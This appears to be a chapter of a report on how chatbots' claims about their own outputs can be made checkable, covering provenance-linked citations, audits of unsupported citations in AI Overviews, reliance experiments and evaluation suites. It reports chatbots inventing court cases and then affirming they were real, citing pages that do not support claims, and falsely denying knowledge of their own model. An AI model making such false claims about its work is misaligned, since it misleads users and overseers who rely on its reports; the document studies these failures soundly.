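A complete record can still be no help to the person who needs it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real session with Google's Gemini. The user, a product manager, uploads a log of visits to an online shop and asks where international mobile shoppers run into trouble. Gemini writes and runs code, then reports that the main drop-off in South Africa is between the cart and the checkout, where "31.30% of users abandon their sessions".

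It isn't clear what the 31.30% is a share of. The manager can click "Show code" to see the program Gemini wrote, which contains the answer, but the manager doesn't program. The code calculates that 67.3% of South African mobile visitors put something in their cart and 36% reached the checkout, then subtracts to get 31.3%. So the figure is a share of all South African mobile visitors. Many readers would understand the sentence to mean the share of visitors with something in their cart who left before the checkout, which is 31.3/67.3, or about 47%.

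Law and colleagues address this by having the software keep a *reference table*. The model calls tools that add, change or remove rows and columns, much as in a spreadsheet's pivot table, rather than writing free-form code. Each row defines a group of visits, such as mobile visits from South Africa, and each column defines a calculation to run on that group. The tools run the calculation and store both the result and the steps that led to it in a cell. Every value in a cell has an identifier.

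The system prompt instructs the model to put each claim in its answer inside a citation tag with the identifiers of the values behind the claim. The tag for 67.3% points to one value, and the tag for 31.3% points to two values with a minus sign between them. If the manager moves the cursor over "31.30%", a panel shows the two filters, the sequence from page view to purchase, and the subtraction 67.3% − 36%, so she can see what the percentage refers to without reading any code.

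As with Codex, the tools write the record, but the model writes the link to it. The model could choose the wrong group of visits or cite the wrong cell, but the panel would show its choice. A developer could also have software work out the cited sum and compare it with the number in the sentence, which would catch some wrong links before anyone saw them. The method only works for calculations that the tools support. Law and colleagues built nine tools with help from an analyst who had more than ten years' experience, and a new field may need others.

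They also built a version that checks claims a user types in. It marks correct claims in blue and incorrect ones in red and highlights the conflicting value in the panel.

### Two experiments with code and citations

Law and colleagues tested these displays in two online experiments with 90 people each, all of whom did work related to data analysis and had some experience with chatbots. In each experiment, they randomly split people into three groups of 30. Everyone rated the accuracy of ten statements about the shop's data, one at a time. The first group saw only the statements, the second saw them with code and its output, and the third saw them with a citation and its panel of steps.

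All ten statements were correct in the first experiment, but in the second the researchers put errors into four of them. Two misstated a correct result, for example by turning "1,844 times higher" into "over 2,000 times". The other two left out a filter, so that a figure for visitors of all ages appeared as the figure for those aged 45 to 70. The citation group saw these four claims, and the inconsistency in the panel, in red.

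The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −3 to +3.

| Rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Accuracy of correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.10 | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| Understanding of its steps | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Accuracy of correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy of incorrect statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
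| Reliability of the chatbot | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Understanding of its steps | 0.97 | 1.90 | 1.77 |

Without an explanation, people in the second experiment rated the wrong statements slightly higher than the right ones. With code, they rated the right ones 2.4 points higher, and with citations about 5 points higher. Law and colleagues don't give standardised effect sizes, but their averages and standard deviations imply that citations lowered the ratings of wrong statements by about 3.5 standard deviations compared with no explanation, and by about 1.8 compared with code. In the first experiment, citations raised the ratings of right statements by about 1.8 standard deviations compared with no explanation. By comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues' warning banners changed trust in a chatbot by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

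For correct statements, the difference between citations and code was not statistically significant in either experiment. Citations significantly improved people's understanding over code only in the first experiment. About half the people in the code groups had little or no programming experience, which is realistic for a consumer chatbot but may make code look less useful than it would be to programmers.

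The result for wrong statements needs the most caution, because the red marking told people which statements were wrong. No group saw the steps without the marking, so the steps' contribution is unknown. Errors could be hard to notice from the steps alone, especially a missing filter, since the reader has to spot something that isn't there. An ordinary answer from the chatbot comes with steps but no red marks. The researchers also made sure the marks were always right, whereas in real use a second agent would have to find the errors. A wrong claim that it missed would appear in blue with steps beneath it, and people might believe it more than if it had no explanation.

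The first experiment can't settle this either, since someone who simply believed every statement with a citation would have done perfectly.

In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong. People who saw code rated the chatbot's reliability at 1.80, while those who saw the errors in red rated it significantly lower, at 0.77. On this evidence, a developer who judged the two displays by how reliable they made the product seem would choose code, even though users missed more errors with it.

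Law and colleagues write only that citations "could" foster appropriate reliance, and they note that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions. Someone who recognises a wrong figure may not know how to correct it. Law and Li, the first two authors, work at a company called Adaptive Machines and were testing their own technique, so the result would be more convincing if an independent group repeated it. The statements were about shop visits, not the chatbot. The study is relevant to self-knowledge claims mainly because "how did you get that figure?" is a question about the system's own steps, and the reference table provides the answer from a record.

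### Getting people to look

Participants in both experiments saw the code or the panel already open beside the statement. Real users would have to open it themselves, and the experiments don't show how many would. Few people are likely to read a log of several hundred steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing users the decisions that need their judgement without overwhelming them with every small one. It also lists "Can I undo this?" among the questions an agent's interface should answer.

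The obvious solution is to have the model summarise its log, but then the user is relying on the model's account again. Fixed rules are safer for choosing what goes at the top. The software can always show deletions, messages sent to other people, payments and failed steps, and fold away the files that the agent only read. For Lemkin, the top of the record might have looked like this, with invented times:

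> "14:02: The agent deleted all tables in your live database. Latest restore point: 13:40. Preview or restore."

The chatbot should be able to read the same record. If a user asks whether a rollback is possible, the software can fetch the list of restore points and put it in the model's input. The software should also show the user the list, since the model could still misreport it.

The contents of some entries have to stay hidden. A shop may keep the wording of an instruction confidential, and the result of a database search may include other customers' addresses or a password. If the software deletes such entries, the log will look complete when it isn't. The software can instead keep the entry and hide only the contents: "The chatbot searched the order database at 10:15. The results are hidden because they include other customers' data."

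## Linking answers to sources that users can check

In 2023, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had invented were real, and it said they were. If the product had linked each case to its judgment, the lawyers could have checked the links instead of asking ChatGPT, and they would have found no judgments for the invented cases.

*GauntletScore* (2026) cites Damien Charlotin's public database, which listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. In September 2026, the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed requiring a person to verify the authorities, quotations and citations in any filing prepared with generative AI. These need separate checks because a real case may not contain the quoted words, or may contain them but not support the lawyer's argument.

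### Where a reference comes from

When a chatbot recalls a reference from training, it predicts the web address just as it predicts the author and title, so the address may be dead or belong to a different article. Software can test each address and hide the ones that fail. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system for legal answers that includes such a test, but it treats whether the source supports the claim as a separate question.

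Chatbots with search usually retrieve sources before they answer, which researchers call *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software numbers the passages it copies into the model's input, the model puts these numbers after its sentences, and the software turns them into links. The software can reject any number that doesn't match a fetched page, so users won't get a link to an invented article.

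Nothing forces a model to base a sentence on the passage it cites, so a well-formed citation doesn't prove that the chatbot used that passage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a study by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside a system that adds such citations. They found that whether the model cites a passage is separate from whether it took the statement from that passage.

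A product can also attach links after the model has written its answer. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website that sent ChatGPT's finished answer to a search engine and showed the top results as citations. Such links can help someone check the answer, but the model didn't consult them when writing it. The search is based on the answer's wording, so a search on a wrong answer may well find pages that repeat the mistake.

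Users may not realise that a product can add links after the chatbot has written its answer. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, one participant regarded a citation as an explanation, because it implied that ChatGPT had given them the information "because it came from this source". When the links are added afterwards, they imply a false claim about how the chatbot produced its answer, even though the chatbot never stated it. A label such as "Pages found after this answer was written" would correct this. The software can choose the right label by checking the product's record of when the search ran.

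### Quotations and coloured highlights

Along with a link, a chatbot can show the passage that is supposed to support its claim, so readers don't have to search a forty-page report for it. Software can automatically check the quotation against the source and block invented quotations before users see them.

An exact quotation can still mislead. For example, a page might contain the sentence "It is a myth that you must keep a child awake after a bump on the head." If a chatbot quotes only "you must keep a child awake after a bump on the head", the words match the page but the meaning is reversed. Developers can reduce this risk by having the chatbot quote whole sentences and letting users click to see the surrounding text.

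Developers often use a second model to judge whether a passage supports a claim. *GANDR* tests one against two annotators with legal training, who labelled 148 claims without seeing the model's verdicts. About 80% of the claims that the model flagged deserved attention, and it flagged about 88% of those that did. But the sample contained equal numbers from each of the model's four verdicts, so it had passed only a quarter of the claims as "supported". The published figures imply that roughly a third of those were doubtful. On that evidence, a developer could use the model's flags to warn people but shouldn't mark every claim it passes as verified.

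Google gave its chatbot Gemini, formerly Bard, a "double-check response" feature that marks statements in colour after the answer is complete. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used similar colours in an experiment. They told participants that green meant Google Search had found content "likely similar to the statement", and that orange meant it had found content likely to differ, or nothing relevant.

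These categories have drawbacks. Green means less than "supported", because a similar page may have copied the same mistake. Orange combines two results that call for different responses. A student should probably drop a claim that a good source contradicts, but a claim about an obscure subject may only need a better search. Developers who build such a feature should give those two results separate colours and open the relevant passage when the user clicks on either.

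### Citation recall and precision

Researchers measure citation quality in two ways. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support whose citations provide it. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an answer makes ten factual statements and contains twelve citations. The citations fully support seven of the statements, so recall is 70%. Nine of the citations support the statement they follow, so precision is 75%.

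A chatbot can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives one of its ten statements a citation that supports it and leaves the other nine uncited, precision is 100% and recall is 10%. If it attaches five links to every statement and only one supports it, recall is 100% and precision is 20%. The student would then have to open up to five pages to find the one that supports a statement.

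Neither measure shows whether the answer is true. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that better citations do not guarantee a more factual answer, because the cited passage can be wrong. Citation quality is more useful for measuring whether someone can check the answer.

### How often citations fail

The newest audit covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a Gemini model writes above ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026 and received overviews for 96.4% of them. They used a classifier to compare each statement with the pages it cited. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor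 after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

The 56.7% covers only statements with citations, so it isn't citation recall. The researchers could score 12,175 of the 24,060 statements, and 56.7% of those is about 6,900 supported statements. Of all the statements, 20.8%, or about 5,000, were factual claims with no citation. Adding these to the 12,175 gives a recall of about 40%.

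Even this may be too favorable to Google, because the count included a statement with an unreadable cited page if another cited page supported it, but excluded it if none did. The correction is also uncertain because it rests on 100 statements that the researchers also judged by hand. The classifier agreed with the researchers on 81 of these and was stricter on 16 of the other 19.

Google's overviews were also more likely to have no citations when the question was high-risk (17.6%) than when it was low-risk (6.4%). The researchers assigned the risk levels themselves by grouping the themes in the questions, so the categories are rough.

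An audit from earlier in the year found a much lower error rate for the same product. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited pages, and about 7% were missing from the text the researchers' software could retrieve.

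The two audits differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Trending searches are often short, while the health questions averaged 44 words and many described a particular person's situation. The size of the unit being counted also matters. If a source supports two of a sentence's three claims, counting claims gives one failure in three, while counting sentences may mark the whole sentence as a failure. Developers who quote a single error rate should therefore say which unit they counted.

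Whole answers are more likely than individual claims to contain something unsupported, because each answer can make several claims. If 11% of claims lack support and the errors are independent, about 69% of ten-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that share. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported, while about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

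Citing better sources doesn't seem to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source and the accuracy of the claims attached to it were largely independent. A link to a respected site may therefore reassure readers without making it much more likely that the site supports the sentence. Agnoli and colleagues also compared the overviews with criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements.

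Newer models don't reliably make fewer of these errors either. *GauntletScore* reports results from October 2026 on a test by the company Vectara, in which models summarise a supplied document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI added unsupported content in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had the right document in their input, so a poor search can't explain the errors.

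Cited pages can themselves be unreliable or unavailable. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites an audit in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. A chatbot can therefore support a made-up claim with a page that another model wrote. The auditors also could not collect text from 27.1% of the cited addresses, because the pages were inaccessible, removed or not text.

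Older figures on chatbots' answers about news are useful mainly as history, because companies have since replaced many of the models tested. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study by 22 public broadcasters of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of more than 3,000 responses, including missing and misleading attributions. DW also describes an earlier BBC study, which found that almost a fifth of answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors.

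### Sources and the answers people gave

Kim and colleagues' experiment with 308 people is the best evidence on how sources affect reliance, because it measured whether people adopted right and wrong answers. They registered the design and analysis in advance. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was right on four and wrong on four. It gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

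The researchers wrote Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and took the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All the sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. Participants could open them, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. The last two columns give average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for wrong replies only.

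| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence in own final answer | Quality of Theta's justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 | 5.44 |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers by less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People agreed with Theta's right answers more often than its wrong ones only when it gave sources.

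In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. This makes the experiment a hard test, and sources may have a different effect on questions people know something about.

The strongest statistical evidence is that sources changed agreement with wrong answers differently from agreement with right ones (p = .002). The increase in agreement with right answers was not significant by itself. People still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources and no explanation.

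Whether to include an explanation depends partly on how accurate the chatbot is. Theta was right half the time, and at that rate people would answer 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. The explanation starts to help once accuracy passes about 57%, because it leads people to reject fewer right answers. It also leads them to accept more wrong ones, which a developer might not want in a product for lawyers.

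Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's wrong reply about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the wrong explanations that were consistent. A product could look for such contradictions and mark them, so that users wouldn't have to open anything.

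### Trust in irrelevant and broken links

Two other experiments seem to show that links make people trust answers whether or not the links are any good. Ding and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. For some participants, the website replaced the real search results with random links from other people's questions. Each citation appeared only as a number, and people had to hover over it to see the web address.

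The paper's summary states that citations raised trust even when they were random, but its results give little support for this. Citations had a 0.39-point benefit, but random ones scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, which leaves random citations only about 0.13 points ahead of none. The researchers didn't report a test of that difference across all answers. Answers where people had looked at a random citation averaged 7.55, slightly below answers without citations, and the difference was not significant.

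The 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with random links and those with valid links is hard to explain by people noticing the bad ones. People moved the mouse over a citation in only about 10% of the answers that had them. If the whole gap came from those answers, trust in them would have had to fall by nearly 3 points, and the actual drop was far smaller. The gap may instead reflect differences between the people in each group. The analysis also treated about 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

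Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. They used nine real AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and kept the text the same while varying what was added to it. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale. The effect was statistically significant but small, less than a tenth of the typical spread in ratings.

In some versions of the answers, the researchers included one bad reference and left the others unchanged. The bad link was broken for five of the seven questions in this comparison and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust hardly changed (a difference of −0.02 points), which shows that people rarely notice or mind one bad link among several good ones. The summary concludes that citations increase trust even when "incorrect or hallucinated", but the experiment didn't test how people would react if every link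 were bad.

The coloured highlights had a larger effect than the references. They lowered trust by 0.16 points, even though some people saw green highlights as well as orange. Versions with only orange scored 0.34 points below versions with both colours. People who saw highlights also spent about five seconds less on each question. Since participants rated each answer as a whole, the results can't show whether they had become more doubtful about the right sentences.

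### How often people look

In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 did so every time they had the chance. Overall, participants clicked on at least one source in 25.8% of the replies that had any. The rate was 63.8% in the researchers' earlier sessions with 16 people, who were thinking aloud over a video call. Being watched may have made them more careful.

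Ding and colleagues' figure of about 10% is lower, even though hovering over a link takes less effort than opening a page. Hovering is also a weaker check, since it showed people only the web address. Of the people who saw five citations, 59 out of 101 hovered over at least one, compared with 24 out of 96 who saw a single citation. The extra links may have given more people a reason to look, or just more chances to pass the mouse over one.

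Li and Aral don't know how many people opened a reference, because they counted every click on the page, including those on the rating scales. People who were shown references made about one extra click for every three questions and spent six seconds longer on each question. That would be enough time to glance at a link but hardly enough to read an article.

These rates come from paid participants who knew they were in a study. Evidence from ordinary use is less direct. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. That figure doesn't include clicks on the citations within an overview, but it suggests that many people stop once they have read the summary.

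When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The difference may partly reflect who clicks, since careful people are more likely both to open a source and to doubt the answer. Even with real and relevant sources in front of them, those who clicked still answered wrongly 63% of the time, and a source doesn't help readers who can't find the relevant line in it.

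### Why the experiments seem to disagree

| | Kim and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's task | Answer set questions | Ask any questions and rate the replies | Rate replies to set questions |
| Links | Three relevant sources with full addresses | One or five numbers, with the address hidden until the mouse was over them | Clickable references, sometimes with one bad one |
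| Main measure | Agreement with right and wrong answers | Trust | Trust and willingness to share |
| Compared right and wrong replies? | Yes | No | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' ratings also rose when Theta gave sources, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, they rated its justification 3.90 instead of 2.81 and felt more confident in their own answers. But the same people accepted fewer wrong answers when Theta gave sources, so their ratings were a poor guide to their reliance. If the researchers had collected only ratings, they might have concluded that sources cause misplaced trust.

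If an answer is right and its links are valid, people should trust it more when they can check it, so higher trust isn't necessarily a mistake. Ding and colleagues didn't score the answers for accuracy, and Li and Aral kept the text the same throughout, so neither experiment shows whether links made people accept more errors.

The quality and visibility of the links probably matter as well. Kim and colleagues' participants could see that a source was, for example, the CIA's page on Brazil, and clicking usually led to helpful information. Ding and colleagues used numbered citations, which looked the same whether the link was random or good. Kim and colleagues' participants also had a reason to click because they had to commit to an answer. Someone who is only rating a reply about gun control can do so without deciding whether it is true.

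None of these results covers the case that the audits give most reason to worry about, a wrong answer with links that don't support it. Kim and colleagues suspect that such links could do harm by making the reply look more trustworthy. Their finding that sources reduce over-reliance therefore applies to products whose links are mostly good, which developers can't assume given Agnoli and colleagues' figures. None of the three experiments tested how people react when a chatbot claims that its references are real.

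For a student with six references, the developer can at least make checking quicker by putting the supporting sentence directly beneath each claim, with the source's title and a link that opens the page at that sentence. She could then compare the two without leaving the chat, which matters if three quarters of replies with sources get no clicks. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, because a persuasive explanation may make people less inclined to look at them. If the software finds no supporting passage, it should leave out the link and print "No source found for this claim", because users who don't open a link can't tell that the page behind it doesn't support the claim.

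## Testing whether a measure works

A developer has to test both what the chatbot says about itself and what people do after reading it, because one can improve without the other. Users can still be misled after a chatbot stops making false claims about itself, for example if a teacher reads "I can't tell" and presses for a guess. A warning banner can make users wary while the chatbot keeps making the same false claims.

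### Questions for the chatbot

To test the statements, the developer needs questions with known answers. The developer can build questions about citations and causes the same way as training questions, by checking which references exist and rerunning requests without a particular instruction. For authorship, the developer can paste in texts by known writers and ask about texts from the same conversation.

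Each question then needs several versions:

- **Wording.** "Did you write this?", "Is this one of yours?" and "My pupil says this is your work, is it?" should get consistent replies. A model may have learned a stock reply to only one of them.
- **Repeats.** If 10% of replies contain a false claim, a single try will miss it nine times in ten, while twenty tries will all miss it only about 12% of the time. Even twenty clean replies are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.
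- **Pressure.** The user pushes back without offering new evidence. Some users should push for a claim ("Just admit you wrote it") and others for a denial ("You can't possibly know that").
- **Tools.** The same question should come with search switched on and off.

The set has 600 prompts, covering ten situations for each of the three kinds of claim. Each situation appears in five wordings, and each wording is used with and without pressure and with tools on and off. Twenty replies per prompt gives 12,000 replies to mark.

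The developer should report overstatement and over-denial separately. Suppose 480 of the 600 prompts have no answer that the chatbot could know. A chatbot that replies "I can't tell" to everything is useless, but it scores 80% on a single accuracy scale. Separate scores would show 0% overstatement on those 480 prompts and 100% over-denial on the other 120.

### Model Spec Evals

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of about this size, with 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec. Each conversation has a rubric stating what counts as compliance. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It scores each reply five times, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. The researchers also wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or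 not, and checked that grading with the rubric matched those labels.

GPT-5 Thinking also got the highest score of the six models Guo and Wolfe report, which could partly reflect a preference for replies like its own. They warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

OpenAI took 20 replies to each prompt, according to the instructions for running its *Model Spec Evals*. By default, the software takes only one reply and grades it once, which gives a noisier result. In a sample run on GPT-4o mini, the pass rate was 62% overall, 67% for the section on seeking the truth and 39% for the section on doing the best work. The grader processed almost 130 times as many tokens as the model it was marking, mostly because it had to read so much for each grade. A test with a one-page rubric would cost far less.

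A clause in the October 2025 version of the Spec requires the assistant to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", and to offer a more detailed audit trail of its actions on request (OpenAI, 2025). Model Spec Evals covers every section of the Spec that concerns text, so it should cover this clause. But it averages fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe report no separate score for self-knowledge claims and don't mention authorship, causes or citations. They list tool use, longer conversations and adversarial settings as later additions, so the test is also a poor check on whether claims stay accurate under pressure or change correctly when the available tools change.

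A reply can also comply with the Spec and be false. In one of the Spec's examples, a company has told Fred, a chatbot built on GPT-4, to hide which model it runs on. When a user asks whether it runs on GPT-4, Fred replies, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI marks this reply as compliant because it follows the company's instruction, but a test of self-knowledge claims should mark it as an over-denial.

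### SpecEval

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One model wrote prompts for each rule, the model under test replied, and a third model judged whether the reply followed the rule. They kept 20 prompts per rule, 2,360 in all. Their main measure, *three-way consistency*, is how often a company's model follows that company's rules, as judged by the company's own model. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%.

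These figures don't rank the companies well, because each company was judged against different rules and by a different judge. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper on a research chatbot called Sparrow. The researchers also developed all the prompts by trying them on GPT-4.1 and chose them to draw out a range of good and bad replies, so the pass rates aren't estimates of how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

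Using a company's own model as the judge is a reasonable minimum standard, but it is risky for claims about self-knowledge. A model that wrongly claims to recognise its own writing may well accept that claim when it marks the reply.

The rules in *SpecEval* are a little more relevant to self-knowledge than Guo and Wolfe's account is. Their categories include expressing uncertainty, not claiming to be human, not claiming to act in the real world and accurately representing the AI system. A chatbot with no tools that falsely said "I've sent the email" would break the rule about real-world actions. None of the categories covers authorship, causes or citations.

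Ahmed and colleagues also found that judges sometimes applied a rule too literally, a fault developers should expect to meet. One of OpenAI's rules required models to respond to imminent danger with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges therefore failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save the person's life. Judges checking whether a chatbot "admits its limits" could make the same mistake and pass an answer that denies too much.

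A judge can't tell from a reply whether a search ran, so the test software should put that information in the rubric, along with who wrote the pasted text and which instructions were in the prompt. The judge then only has to decide what the reply claims, and people can check a sample of its decisions.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

Once the chatbot's statements are accurate, the developer has to find out how users respond to them. Watching what users do is much more reliable than asking how much they trust the chatbot, though asking is the cheapest method. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people's ratings of their own reliance with how often they followed the AI system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

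Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that people may also follow advice without trusting its source. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which people accepted AI advice despite reservations about the system. In the warning-banner experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, ratings fell without a clear change in what people intended to do. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, ratings were lowest for the display that best helped people catch errors.

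Ratings can help explain a result, for example by showing whether people ignored a notice because they didn't believe it. Researchers should collect them after the decision, since a question about trust can make people more wary.

### Who changed their mind?

Counting how often people agree with right and wrong answers is better than asking about trust, but it includes cases where they would have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a decision before the advice and another after it. They leave out the cases where the first decision and the advice were both right or both wrong, and calculate two rates from the rest:

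- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which someone switched to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which someone kept the right answer, among those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

Suppose people follow 80 of an AI's 100 right answers, but had already reached 60 of those answers on their own. The advice changed their minds in only 20 of the 40 cases where they had initially disagreed with it, so relative AI reliance is 50%.

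Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the system. This raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant result (p = .05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, so a survey of trust alone would not have revealed the change in reliance.

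*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, found that ten used relative AI reliance as a measure. Others counted over-reliance and under-reliance directly. Because the field hasn't settled on a common measure, it's important to publish the underlying counts so other researchers can calculate the one they prefer.

### General distrust or better judgement

Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse how much people rely on AI advice with how good their decisions are. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one. Without any measure, people follow 80 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. A developer tries two measures, A and B.

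| | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 100 | 80 | 65 | 79 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 100 | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| Correct decisions, of 200 | 120 | 120 | 139 |
| Right minus wrong answers followed | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Right divided by wrong answers followed | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.98 |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.06 |

Measure A prevents 15 mistakes but causes 15 others, because it has only made people more distrustful. Measure B prevents 20 and causes one, because people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the developer looked only at wrong answers, both measures would seem to work.

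Whether a measure seems to help also depends on the choice of statistic. Bo and colleagues used the ratio in the fifth row, which makes Measure A look like a slight improvement. The last row gives *d′*, a statistic from *signal detection theory* that separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their general willingness to say yes. It is calculated by converting each rate to a position on a bell curve and subtracting one from the other, so without a measure *d′* = Φ⁻¹(0.80) − Φ⁻¹(0.60) ≈ 0.59. By this statistic, Measure A looks slightly harmful. Developers should choose the statistic before they see the results.

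Real measures often resemble A. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, concludes from an experiment with three measures that making people work harder can change how much they rely on a chatbot overall without helping them tell good advice from bad. The opposite mistake is to credit a measure that only makes people follow more advice, whether right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people got better at telling the two apart. If advice is mostly right, anything that makes people follow more of it will improve the overall score.

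Whether general distrust is useful depends on how often the chatbot is right. The table shows what share of decisions would be correct if people followed chatbots of different accuracy at the same rates.

| Chatbot's answers that are right | No measure | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 57% | 64% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 90% | 76% | 64% | 77% |

The teacher's chatbot, whose "yes" was right one time in five, is in the first row, where even Measure A helps. The same notice would do harm on a chatbot that checks references well. Failing an innocent pupil is probably worse than missing an essay written by a chatbot, so a school might accept some general distrust even where it doesn't increase the number of correct decisions.

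### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested these measures against each other on a chatbot's claims about itself. Researchers could do so by giving people a decision to make and randomly assigning each person to one of four groups. One group would see only the chatbot's confident claim, and the others would each see one of the measures in the table.

| The chatbot's claim | Notice beside it | Admission in place of it | Record the user can open | Decision |
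|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I wrote this essay." | "Don't use this answer as evidence." | "I can't tell whether I wrote this." | A search of the school's saved chats | Accept the essay, question the pupil or report him |
| "I chose this laptop for its battery life." | "These reasons may not have caused the recommendation." | "The shop told me to favour its brand. I can't tell how much that mattered." | The shop's instruction and the result without it | Buy the laptop or compare others |
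| "All six references are real." | "The chatbot has not looked these up." | "I wrote these from memory." | The search result for each reference | Keep or remove each reference |

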